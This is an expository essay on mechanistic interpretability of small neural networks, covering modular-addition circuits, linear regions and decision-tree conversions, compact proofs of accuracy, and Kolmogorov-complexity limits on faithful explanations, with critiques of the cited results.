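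The reason is that most neurons also carry a second, weaker wave at double their main frequency. Its contribution to the score is proportional to

−cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)) · cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

For inputs on opposite sides of the circle, cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)) is close to −1, so this term favours the correct answer exactly where the Pizza score is close to zero. Together, the two waves give scores that look like the Clock's. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the |*x*|/2 part of ReLU's contribution, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for 85%.

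### Exact about the mechanism

The earlier accounts have held up less well as descriptions of the network's intermediate values. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks of both supposed types, including the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the values going into a group of middle-layer neurons form the same flat disc, the shape you get by averaging or adding two points on a circle. Two numbers capture over 99% of the variation in each group. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

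If this is right, the Clock formula describes many networks' scores well but is a poor description of how they compute them. The proof assumes that each neuron receives exactly one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, which is only approximately true of trained networks, but the evidence from the networks themselves is fairly strong. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes mechanistic analysis as having recovered the algorithm, in the form of trigonometric identities that implement modular addition. That description is too generous if it means that every step is known.

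Even the cosines may be an idealisation. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons to add on a 97-hour clock and found that the weights leading into most neurons follow square waves, which jump between a high and a low value with few values in between. Swaroop then replaced all the weights with ideal waves that had the same frequencies and phases. The original networks got 99.98% of unseen sums right on average, compared with 99.96% using cosines throughout and 99.92% using square waves for the input weights and cosines for the output weights. Accuracy can't show which shape the network uses, so an auditor who cares about the mechanism has to look at the weights.

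Descriptions can also differ without contradicting each other. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, relate the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about combining remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency in a network picks out a set of candidate answers, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. Because 59 is prime, the sets are not true remainder classes, so McCracken and colleagues call the algorithm approximate. They find that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the size of the clock. This explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. A person could know that without knowing how the neurons at one frequency produce their wave,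 which Yip and colleagues explain, and vice versa.

### Exact about an idealisation

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive another formula that, like the integral identity, is exact for a network slightly different from the real one. It gives the scores of a network with a finite number of neurons, assuming that the neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, that every frequency has the same number of neurons, and that the phases balance perfectly. Up to an overall scale, each answer's score then starts at −1. The correct answer gains *p*/2, where *p* is the number of hours on the clock, and the answers 2*a* and 2*b* gain *p*/4 each.

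On a 23-hour clock with inputs 3 and 5, for example, the correct answer 8 scores 10.5, the answers 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all the others score −1. The formula gives the right answer for every input, and it also predicts which wrong answers score highest, which the network's accuracy doesn't show.

To justify studying squares, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with other functions in a trained network, without retraining it. The network still got every sum right with squares or absolute values, but only 4% right with cubes. Its answers therefore survive the change to squares, but its scores may not have, and the formula describes the scores. He and colleagues call their account a "full mechanistic interpretation" of the learned model, which seems too strong for an exact formula about a different network.

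Other exact results apply only in the limit. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network built from cosine waves with random phases gives the correct sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Swaroop proves a similar result for both cosines and square waves, and also built such networks for the 97-hour clock to see how they do at ordinary sizes. With cosines throughout, the average accuracy was:

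| Neurons | Sums correct |
|---|---|
| 16 | 4% |
| 64 | 37% |
| 128 | 75% |
| 256 | 98% |
| 512 | 99.99% |

The same theorem applies to every row, so by itself it doesn't help decide whether to trust a network of a particular size. The trained networks with 256 neurons do better than the 98% in the table, so training seems to produce better phases or frequencies than chance does.

### Whether the middle layer is understood

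The integral does well on most of the standards for understanding. It is far shorter than a list of 3,481 results. Anyone who knows some calculus can understand it, whereas networks trained to combine permutations require much more background. Someone who knows calculus can also predict, without calculating, that scores will be weakest for numbers on opposite sides of a circle and that uneven phases will cause errors.

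The integral answers what-if questions about changes inside the network better than neuron 7's formula does. If someone deleted all the neurons with phases in one part of the circle, the integral would lose the area under that part of the curve, and the sums most affected would be those whose curve is far from zero there. The integral is also hard to vary. If the outgoing phase were triple the incoming phase instead of double, the integral would be zero for every answer, and the layer would be useless. This explains why the weights need the doubling that Yip and colleagues found in them.

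The formula's components also appear in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and must draw their modular sum. The generator contains the products of sines and cosines that the trigonometric identities for *a* + *b* require.

The integral's weak point is faithfulness. It explains most of what the trained layer does but doesn't describe the layer exactly. It leaves out the second wave, which changes the scores enough to make the wrong algorithm look right, and it treats the uneven phases as even. A reader would still need every neuron's weights to compute the layer's values without error. The integral is enough for an auditor who wants to know how a ReLU layer can double an angle. But an auditor who needs to know how close the network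 comes to a wrong answer on a particular input would have to add the second wave and the measured phases, or run the network.

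## Compare the description's length with the network's

A trained network always has an exact description, but that description may be as long as the network or much longer. Two well-known constructions convert a ReLU network into a list of linear formulas or a decision tree. Either form looks easier to read than the network and matches its output on every input.

### A list of linear pieces

For any given input, each ReLU neuron is either on or outputs zero (off). If the neurons that are off are deleted, the remaining multiplications and additions simplify to one weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Inputs that switch on the same neurons share the same formula, so the network divides its possible inputs into regions with one linear formula each. A complete list of these regions and formulas describes the network exactly.

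The formula for neuron 7 in ARC's network has pieces of this kind. After ten inputs, the maximum is either zero or one of the ten, so "maximum minus latest input" stands for eleven linear formulas. For example, *x*₃ − *x*₁₀ applies when the third input is positive and larger than all the others. The single formula is preferable to a list of all eleven.

In a deep network the list can grow very quickly. Take a single input *x* between 0 and 1, and a layer of two neurons that computes

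T(*x*) = 2 · ReLU(*x*) − 4 · ReLU(*x* − ½)

Between 0 and ½ only the first neuron is on, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Between ½ and 1 both neurons are on, and the output falls back to 0, which makes two pieces. If this output is fed into a second copy of the layer, the second output rises and falls once while the first rises and again while the first falls, which makes four pieces with breaks at ¼, ½ and ¾. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces.

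| Layers | Neurons | Numbers that define the network | Linear pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 40 | 120 | 1,048,576 |

The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives a similar example with four neurons per layer, which has 4 × 4 = 16 pieces after two layers and 4ᴸ after L layers. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that each layer divides the previous layer's pieces, so the new total is the number of parts from all the old pieces combined. If each layer divides every piece into at least C parts, L layers produce at least Cᴸ pieces.

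*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that a network's maximum number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the number of neurons in each layer. By its formula, a network with two inputs and five layers of eight neurons can have at least 2.4 million pieces, while the same forty neurons in a single layer can produce at most 821.

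These figures describe what is possible, and typical networks have far fewer pieces. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that before training, the average number of pieces along any straight line through the inputs grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Its experiments suggest that the total stays far below the exponential maximum after training too. But a straight line through a space with thousands of dimensions crosses very few of the pieces, so the full list for a large network would still be far too long to write down.

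The number of pieces is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. The twenty-layer network in the table has over a million pieces, but a person can describe it as folding a strip in half twenty times. The list of pieces is so long because it records each piece separately instead of the repeated fold.

### The same pieces as a decision tree

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, gives a recipe for turning a network into one:

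1. Ask whether the input to the first neuron is above zero, and make a branch for each answer. Do the same for the other neurons in the first layer.
2. On each branch, the on-off pattern of the first layer is now fixed, so the layer is just a weighted sum. Combine it with the weights of the next layer, which turns each neuron there into a question about the original inputs.
3. Continue to the last layer, and write the remaining linear formula at the end of each branch.

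Aytekin applied this to a network trained to output *x*². It has two layers of two neurons, with a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them. Four questions give sixteen branches, but most are contradictory, since no number is both below −1.16 and above 0.32. After Aytekin removed those, five were left:

| Input | The network's output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67*x* − 3.22 |
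| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00*x* − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37*x* − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55*x* + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47*x* − 2.83 |

This description lets a reader see that the network has missed the symmetry of *x*², and that it will do badly on large inputs because the last formula is a straight line. For an input of 10, the network gives about 32 instead of 100. But the tree contains 14 numbers, one more than the network. People can evidently understand a network through an exact description that is no shorter, at least when the network has one input and they can draw its output as a graph.

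The tree's advantage in length disappears quickly in larger networks. Aytekin's second example, which separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, needs 39 numbers as a tree and 15 as a network. If the first layer has 64 neurons, the tree starts with 2⁶⁴ branches. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exactly equivalent tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network (one without loops), but notes that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. ARC's network has a loop that runs ten times through sixteen neurons. Unrolled into a tree, it would have 160 questions on each path and about 10⁴⁸ branches before anyone removed the contradictory ones, whereas the network has 432 weights.

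The questions also get harder to read as the number of inputs grows. With one input, each question is whether *x* is above or below a threshold, but with a thousand, each question is whether a weighted sum of all thousand is above zero.

*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses networks to build decision trees, because M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ endpoints. On this view, a network is a compressed tree, so writing out the tree undoes the compression.

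Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, limit the tree's size by building only the branches that the training data use. They estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory as a tree, compared with at least 2 × 10²³ gigabytes for an earlier method. Even the smaller tree would be far larger than the network, since the weights would fit in a tenth of a gigabyte if those neurons were in two equal layers. Monke and colleagues accept that the trees may be too complex to understand, and use them mainly to calculate how much each input contributes to the result. The smaller tree also has no branch for an input that switches on a combination of neurons that no training example did. Someone can add the branch later, but an auditor worried about unusual inputs would want it from the start.

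### Pieces as the units of description

Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture argue that the regions are worth taking seriously even though there are so many. They call the regions *polytopes*, the mathematical term for flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions.

Black and colleagues start from a weakness in the usual unit, a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed mixture of neurons. Researchers would like a direction to keep its meaning when it gets stronger, but a stronger signal can switch later neurons on or off, which changes how the rest of the network treats it. When Black's team scaled up an image classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier identified the animal as a cheetah. No neuron switches inside a single polytope, so a direction has the same effect throughout it.

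Neighbouring polytopes usually differ in the state of one neuron, so their formulas tend to be similar. Black and colleagues suggest that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes that do similar things. They give each polytope a code of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on, so researchers can group similar codes without listing every polytope.

The evidence for this is mixed. Groups of similar codes in GPT-2, an early language model, mostly had a single meaning. In the image classifier, the boundaries between polytopes were slightly denser between pictures of different things than between pictures of the same thing. The theory also predicted that boundaries would be concentrated where scaling up the activations changed the classifier's answer, but they were not. Some directions kept one meaning across many polytopes, and for these the direction, which is the older and simpler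 unit, would be enough. Black and colleagues say they are not sure that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

Grouping also gives up exactness, because each polytope in a group still has its own formula and any single formula for the group is an approximation. An auditor would have a manageable number of groups to study, but an exact account would have to cover every polytope, and there are too many of them.

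### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers can measure how much computation a description saves instead of how long it is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a given figure. Anyone can prove this by running the network on every possible input and counting the correct answers, but someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove it with less computation. A proof that takes much less computation than trying every input is called a *compact proof*.

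Gross and colleagues tested the idea on a task with a simple solution. The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to name the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to try them all. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points. The networks are transformers, the type behind most chatbots, but with only one attention layer and no ReLU neurons.

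An attention layer gives each number in the sequence a share of the influence over the answer. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number that is smaller by one, so the largest usually dominates. The layer then copies the dominant number to the output, and the order of the sequence hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues turned different amounts of this knowledge into 102 proof strategies. A strategy that leaves some sequences unchecked has to assume the worst about them, so the accuracy it proves may be well below the true figure. These are five of the strategies, with results averaged over the networks:

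| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only simplified sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also replace the attention scores with a simple pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the pattern's errors | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

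The simplified sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network of this type is right about all the simplified versions of a sequence, it is right about the sequence itself. For example, they can establish that the network is right about 10, 40, 25, 7 by checking sequences such as 10, 40, 10, 7 and 25, 40, 25, 7. This takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every sequence, and the guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower.

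The proof with 2²¹ operations also uses how attention depends on a number's size. Numbers far below the largest get so little attention that the proof can treat them as a group and assume that the worst of them is present. This is quicker, but some sequences that the network gets right no longer count towards the guarantee. The guaranteed 70% is still far above the 6% or so that a network would score by always answering 63.

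Compact proofs are most valuable when there are too many inputs to try. For lists of twenty numbers, trying them all would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but checking simplified sequences proves an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting its *unexplained dimensions*. These are the numbers that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming that the proof's claims about the network's structure are true. Trying every sequence assumes nothing about the structure, so it treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences, which is 2³⁰ numbers. Checking simplified sequences needs only five smaller tables, with 12,800 numbers in total, or roughly 2¹⁴.

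The network itself has 8,320 weights, or about 2¹³. The proof that guarantees 95.3% has more unexplained dimensions than that, and the proof that guarantees 70.2% has about as many. Only the proofs that replace the attention scores with a simple pattern have clearly fewer. The number of unexplained dimensions therefore shows how much structure a proof uses, but a low number compared with brute force doesn't mean the proof is a shorter description than the weights.

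The table is also odd in that the proven accuracy mostly gets worse as the amount left unexplained gets smaller. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a shorter account of a network loses something unless the network fits a simple pattern perfectly. When they compared different networks using the same kind of proof, the networks whose attention scores came closest to the simple pattern tended to have the highest proven accuracy, even though the proofs were equally long.

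### Small errors with no pattern

Assuming the worst can greatly weaken what a proof guarantees. Suppose one part of a network adds *y* to a score and another part subtracts *y*, where *y* is between 0 and 63. The two always cancel. But a proof that examines them separately has to allow for adding 0 while subtracting 63, a total of −63. Someone who knows that the parts cancel can avoid this. Gross and colleagues use a trick of this kind in the 2²¹-operation proof, and without it the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

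For some errors, nobody knows of a pattern that would help. Gross and colleagues call these *structureless errors*. Their main example is the attention scores, which come from multiplying four tables of weights. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, is about 500 times as strong as the next strongest. After they remove the simple patterns, the rest looks like noise. In the network they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise does little harm.

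A proof can establish 1.85 by multiplying out all four tables, but that is one of the computationally heavy steps a shorter proof needs to avoid. The alternative is to measure the noise in each table separately and assume that it combines in the worst possible way. One calculation of this kind shows that the total is at most 43. Another, which takes less computation, shows only that it is at most 2,732. That is several times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so this limit doesn't rule out the noise completely overwhelming the pattern.

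Gross and colleagues found a better method that lowers the limit to 5.7 without multiplying all four tables together. Proofs of this type give the 67.5% guarantee. A version that needs less computation gives a limit of 97, and the average guarantee drops to 31.6%, although the network is equally accurate in both cases.

This problem arose in a network with one layer and is likely to get worse as errors pass through more layers. Yip and colleagues' guarantee for modular addition was loose for much the same reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up. They suggest researchers might settle for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case. Surprise accounting also avoids assuming the worst case. It counts, in bits, the checking an explanation required and what it leaves unexplained.

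The same obstacle appears in more recent work on language models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* shows how to build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features across several layers at once. In principle this removes the need to write a proof by hand for each network. In a small model that writes children's stories, the resulting limits were informative within a single layer but useless for the whole model. One source of error is that several features usually feed into the same neuron, and on average the strongest contributes only 30% of the total. Training the crosscoder to avoid such mixtures raised that share to 80%, but made its reconstruction of the model's activations about 20% worse. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) can likewise guarantee how closely an interpretable stand-in matches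 a language model, but only one layer at a time, because the checking software can't yet handle a complete model.

### Whether a shorter proof means more understanding

Gross and colleagues conclude that compact proofs both require and provide understanding. The evidence that they require it is stronger than the evidence that they provide it. The parts of the proof they failed to shorten mostly dealt with parts of the network they couldn't explain, such as exactly how it copies a number to the output. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* cites a similar result by Wu and colleagues, who studied networks that combine elements of a mathematical group. A more detailed explanation of those networks gave a better guarantee from a proof of the same length.

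The proofs may not have taught anyone much. They show, for instance, that the last number in the sequence has little effect on the answer except through attention. But Gross and colleagues had already worked out the network's method with ordinary interpretability techniques, and they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations found by other means.

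Each proof also combines a theorem about all networks of this type with a computation on one network's weights. Gross and colleagues count only the computation, because they expect any reasonable theorem to be much shorter than the weights. This makes sense as a measure of length, but it leaves out the theorem, which contains most of the reasoning a person has to follow. An auditor could rerun the computation and confirm that the accuracy is at least 70% without knowing why the theorem is true. A short computation is therefore a sign that the proof's designer understood something, but it doesn't show that the auditor does.

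Even the designer may not have needed to know much about this network. The largest saving, from 2⁴⁷ operations to 2²⁵, depends mainly on the theorem about simplified sequences, which holds for any one-layer, attention-only transformer, whatever it has learned. Gross and colleagues write that before they approximate the attention scores, they "haven't really said much" about what the model is doing.

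People can also understand a network well without being able to prove much about it. "It pays most attention to the largest number and copies it" takes a few seconds to grasp and correctly predicts nearly every answer, yet the proofs that use this explanation most fully guarantee a minimum accuracy of less than 70%. Gross and colleagues treat weak guarantees as a sign of gaps in understanding. They are right if understanding a network includes knowing why its small errors never add up to a large one. That standard is too strict for someone who only wants to know the network's method, but reasonable for an auditor looking for rare failures, which may be the cases where the errors do add up.

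If computers learn to find short proofs by themselves, a proof's length will be an even weaker sign of what people understand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) already presents algorithms that search a vision model for a small subnetwork and prove that it agrees with the full model throughout a region of inputs. The algorithms can also guarantee, in several senses, that the subnetwork is minimal, but someone would still have to work out what it does. Gross and colleagues describe a similar limit in their own example, where a person looking at the main pattern in the attention scores soon notices that it rises almost linearly with the size of the number. Gross and colleagues wouldn't expect an automatic search for compact proofs to report this, because their proofs don't need it.

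## Ask how short a complete description could be

A list of linear pieces can be enormous even when the network is simple enough to describe briefly in another form. The standard measure of how short a complete description can be is *Kolmogorov complexity*. Some researchers have used it to argue that no explanation of a capable AI system can be both brief and exact.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. For example, the digits 01 repeated a million times take up two million bits, but a one-line program with a loop can print them. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, says that a program for a string of *n* ones needs a fixed number of bits for the loop, plus log₂ *n* bits to write down *n*. A program for a billion ones therefore needs about 30 bits plus the loop.

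Most strings have no such short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than *n* − *k* bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A record of coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes its value for every input. The twenty-layer network that folds a strip in half twenty times has over a million linear pieces, but its complexity is tiny, because a program can repeat the fold. For neuron 7 with rounded weights, the Python expression shows that the complexity is at most 120 bits.

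That figure assumes that the program is in Python. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) explains why the choice of language makes only a limited difference, using the example of self-extracting archives, which are compressed files packaged with the program that opens them. Similarly, a Python program can be packaged with a Python interpreter written in another language, so changing the language adds at most the length of an interpreter. That length is negligible next to a language model with billions of weights, but it is much longer than the formula for neuron 7. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore more informative about large objects than small ones.

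### A simpler function must be wrong somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation of an AI system as a second function, *g*, that approximates the system's own function, *f*. Rao counts *g* as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below some threshold. His "complexity gap theorem" is that if *g* is simpler than *f* by more than a fixed constant, the two differ on at least one input.

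The proof follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't need the constant. If *g* matched *f* on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. Then *f* could not be more complex than *g*, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is true, but it rules out less than it seems. "Simpler than *f*" means simpler than the shortest program for *f*, which may be much shorter than the network's weights. The folding network has 120 numbers, and a far shorter program computes the same function. The theorem also guarantees only that a simpler description gets at least one output wrong. Rao derives from this a minimum for the worst error, equal to the smallest possible difference between a right output and a wrong one. If the outputs are yes or no, that minimum is one complete mistake. But if an output can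 be any real number, as a feature's value usually can, a wrong value can be arbitrarily close to the right one, so the guaranteed minimum is zero.

This weakens the policy conclusion that Rao draws. He argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error, because the error grows as models become more complex than people can grasp. But the minimum error in his theorem is the same whether an explanation is a hundred bits too short or a billion. His conclusion may still be true of real systems, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

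Rao also claims that an explanation simpler than *f* must have some average error over the inputs that actually occur. A counterexample shows that this is false. Suppose a system takes 20-bit inputs, but only those that begin with 0 ever occur, and *f* outputs 0 for all of them. For each of the 524,288 inputs that begin with 1, someone chose the output by tossing a coin. A program for *f* will almost certainly need about 524,288 bits to cover those inputs. The function that always outputs 0 needs only a few bits, and its average error is zero because it is never wrong on an input that occurs.

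Rao's proof addresses cases like this but contains a mistake. He replaces *f* with a version that is simple on the inputs that never occur, and shows that this version has a short description. He then argues that adding the corrections for those inputs would describe *f* in fewer bits than its shortest program, which is impossible. But in the example, the corrections take up all 524,288 bits, so there is no saving and no contradiction.

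His theorem about random functions, which give a random yes or no for each *n*-bit input, has a similar problem. According to the theorem, an explanation that is more than about *n* bits shorter than the full table of answers will be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But with 20-bit inputs, a program could store all the answers except the last 10,000 and say "no" for those. It would be nearly 10,000 bits shorter than the table and wrong on at most 1% of inputs. Rao's counting argument does work for much shorter explanations, those less than about 18% as long as the table.

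A later result of Rao's shows that the length of a description can depend heavily on which inputs occur. He considers a smooth function whose inputs have 1,000 dimensions but in practice lie close to a 10-dimensional surface. Halving the acceptable error makes the description he constructs about 2¹⁰ (roughly a thousand) times longer, instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times. An auditor should therefore decide which inputs a description has to cover before asking how short it could be. For example, the function that always outputs 0 is a perfect explanation if only ordinary inputs matter, but it is useless to someone who worries that an attacker will send an input beginning with 1.

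### An inequality between accuracy and length

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more substantial result that also takes the system's performance into account. They argue that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet all four of these conditions:

- The system works in a complex environment, where the right outputs depend on the inputs in a complicated way.
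- The system performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is *completely faithful*, so that a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone likes.

Interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so Suzuki and Wang consider an explanation's length instead. They reason that people can't interpret an explanation that is too long to read, so if no short explanation exists, no interpretable one does either.

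For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a completely faithful explanation *e* of how the model responds to *x*, they prove that

−log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) + L·|*e*| + 2 log₂(L·|*e*| + 1) ≥ C(*y*|*x*) + *c*

The terms are as follows:

- Q(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the answer *y*. The whole term −log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) is the *log-perplexity*, which measures in bits how much the answer surprises the model. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a log-perplexity of 10 bits. Good models have low log-perplexity on the right answers.
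- |*e*| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits that any character takes up. For plain ASCII text, L is 7.
- The term with the second logarithm is a small allowance for marking where the explanation ends.
- C(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer when it receives the question.
- *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the question or the answer. It is negative, so it weakens the requirement.

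The proof turns the explanation into part of a program that produces the answer:

1. The explanation makes it possible to calculate the model's probability for every answer to *x*.
2. A standard method then gives each answer a code word, with shorter ones for likelier answers. The code word for *y* is about −log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) bits long.
3. A program that contains the explanation and this code word can recalculate the probabilities and find out which answer the code word stands for.
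4. That program produces *y* from *x*, so it can't be shorter than C(*y*|*x*), the length of the shortest program that does so.

The inequality concerns answers that are complicated but that the model can still predict, as two extreme cases show. If the right answer to a question is a fresh series of a million coin tosses, its complexity is about a million bits. No model can predict the tosses, so the log-perplexity is also about a million bits, and the explanation can be as short as "every series is equally likely". If the right answer is instead always the same series of a million tosses, a good model gives it a probability close to 1. The log-perplexity is then near zero, so the explanation has to contain the whole series.

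Most cases are somewhere in between. Suppose the answers need 1,000,000 bits and the model's log-perplexity is 200,000. Ignoring the constant, the explanation has to supply the other 800,000 bits. The allowance for marking its end is only 39 bits, so at 7 bits per character, a completely faithful explanation needs roughly 114,000 ASCII characters.

That is about 25,000 words, using Suzuki and Wang's figure of 4.6 characters per word. At the 238 words per minute they quote for non-fiction, someone could read it in under two hours. But a minimum-length explanation would have almost no repetition or padding, so it would look more like a compressed file than prose.

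### What the inequality leaves open

The example depends on a very long answer. An answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length, because a program can always just print it, so an answer that needs 1,000,000 bits must have at least about 143,000 ASCII characters, as many as a short book. If a chatbot's replies are never longer than 2,000 characters, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than that. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the explanation for any one question, apart from a constant. But this minimum is only the length required for the most demanding question, so it doesn't rule out a one-page explanation of the whole chatbot, which nobody expects to exist.

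Treating many questions as one long question gives a stronger result. Suppose a network has memorised 100,000 phone numbers of seven random digits each. Together, the answers take about 2.3 million bits. If the network recalls them perfectly, its log-perplexity is zero, so a complete explanation needs about 330,000 characters. That length is plausible because the explanation has to include the phone numbers.

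The constant *c* can also be large. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, it includes the length of the program that interprets the explanation, which stands in for the reader. In the earlier example, a 100-kilobyte interpreter could contain all 800,000 missing bits, and the inequality would then set no minimum length for the explanation. Human readers know far more than that. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) cites an estimate that people know more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

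Under this result, many of a model's features could still have exact one-line formulas, even if a complete description of the model would be extremely long. Suzuki and Wang note that their argument also covers a network's internal values if these are counted as part of its output. But if the output is only the value of neuron 7 in the network with rounded weights, a very short program can calculate it from the inputs, so the inequality imposes almost no constraint.

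The inequality also applies only to completely faithful explanations. It sets no minimum length for an explanation that gets every probability right to within a tenth of a percentage point, and Suzuki and Wang leave such explanations to future work. They conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. The advice to researchers is sensible, but "always" is too strong in the claim about governance, because Suzuki and Wang mention that a system that only copies its input is trivial to explain completely.

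Suzuki and Wang's requirement that an explanation be short is also debatable. They calculate that someone reading nonstop for a year would get through about 4 billion bits, while a model with a billion weights takes up 16 billion. They add that the record for memorising the digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. So nobody can take in a large model's weights as a whole. But people often work with descriptions they will never read from beginning to end, such as encyclopedias and the source code of operating systems. They divide the material into modules, read the ones they need and rely on short summaries of the rest. Suzuki and Wang rightly point out that explanations that are long because they repeat themselves have short equivalents, but they don't consider explanations that people read in parts.

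Finally, nobody can calculate the complexity term. Suzuki and Wang accept this. They hypothesize that no short program could do what large language models do, and their evidence is that computers could not generate good text until large models arrived. This is reasonable evidence, but without a value for the complexity term, an auditor can't use the inequality to work out how long the explanation of any real system has to be.

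### Why nobody can prove that a description is the shortest

In the early 1960s, Chaitin took a programming course at Columbia University in which the students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. He recalls that they knew their failure to improve on the best program didn't show that it was the shortest. To be sure that the shortest program for printing the prime numbers had 28 instructions, they would have needed a proof, and they never found a way to begin one.

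Chaitin later showed that such proofs are usually impossible. His argument is based on a paradox about "the smallest positive integer that cannot be defined by an English phrase with fewer than a billion characters", a phrase that defines the number in far fewer than a billion characters. The version for programs goes like this:

1. Choose a set of axioms for mathematics. A computer can check proofs mechanically, so a program can generate every possible proof in order of length.
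2. Have the program stop at the first proof that some particular string has a complexity of more than a billion bits, and print that string.
3. This program is short. It needs a fixed routine for checking proofs, and about 30 bits to write down the number one billion.
4. If it ever stopped, a short program would have printed a string that no short program can print. So, provided that the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists.

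The same reasoning works for any sufficiently large number. Every set of axioms therefore has a limit, and nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds it. Shen roughly estimates that the limit is usually no more than 100,000 bits for the standard axioms of arithmetic or set theory. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) suggests that it might be 5,000 bits for set theory. A million coin tosses almost certainly produce a string with a complexity far above 100,000 bits, but nobody can prove this from those axioms.

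The exact value of the limit means little. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports the philosopher Panu Raatikainen's objection that the value depends heavily on the programming language, and that someone could design a language for which it is zero. This is a good objection to treating the value as a measure of how much information the axioms contain, but every language still has a limit.

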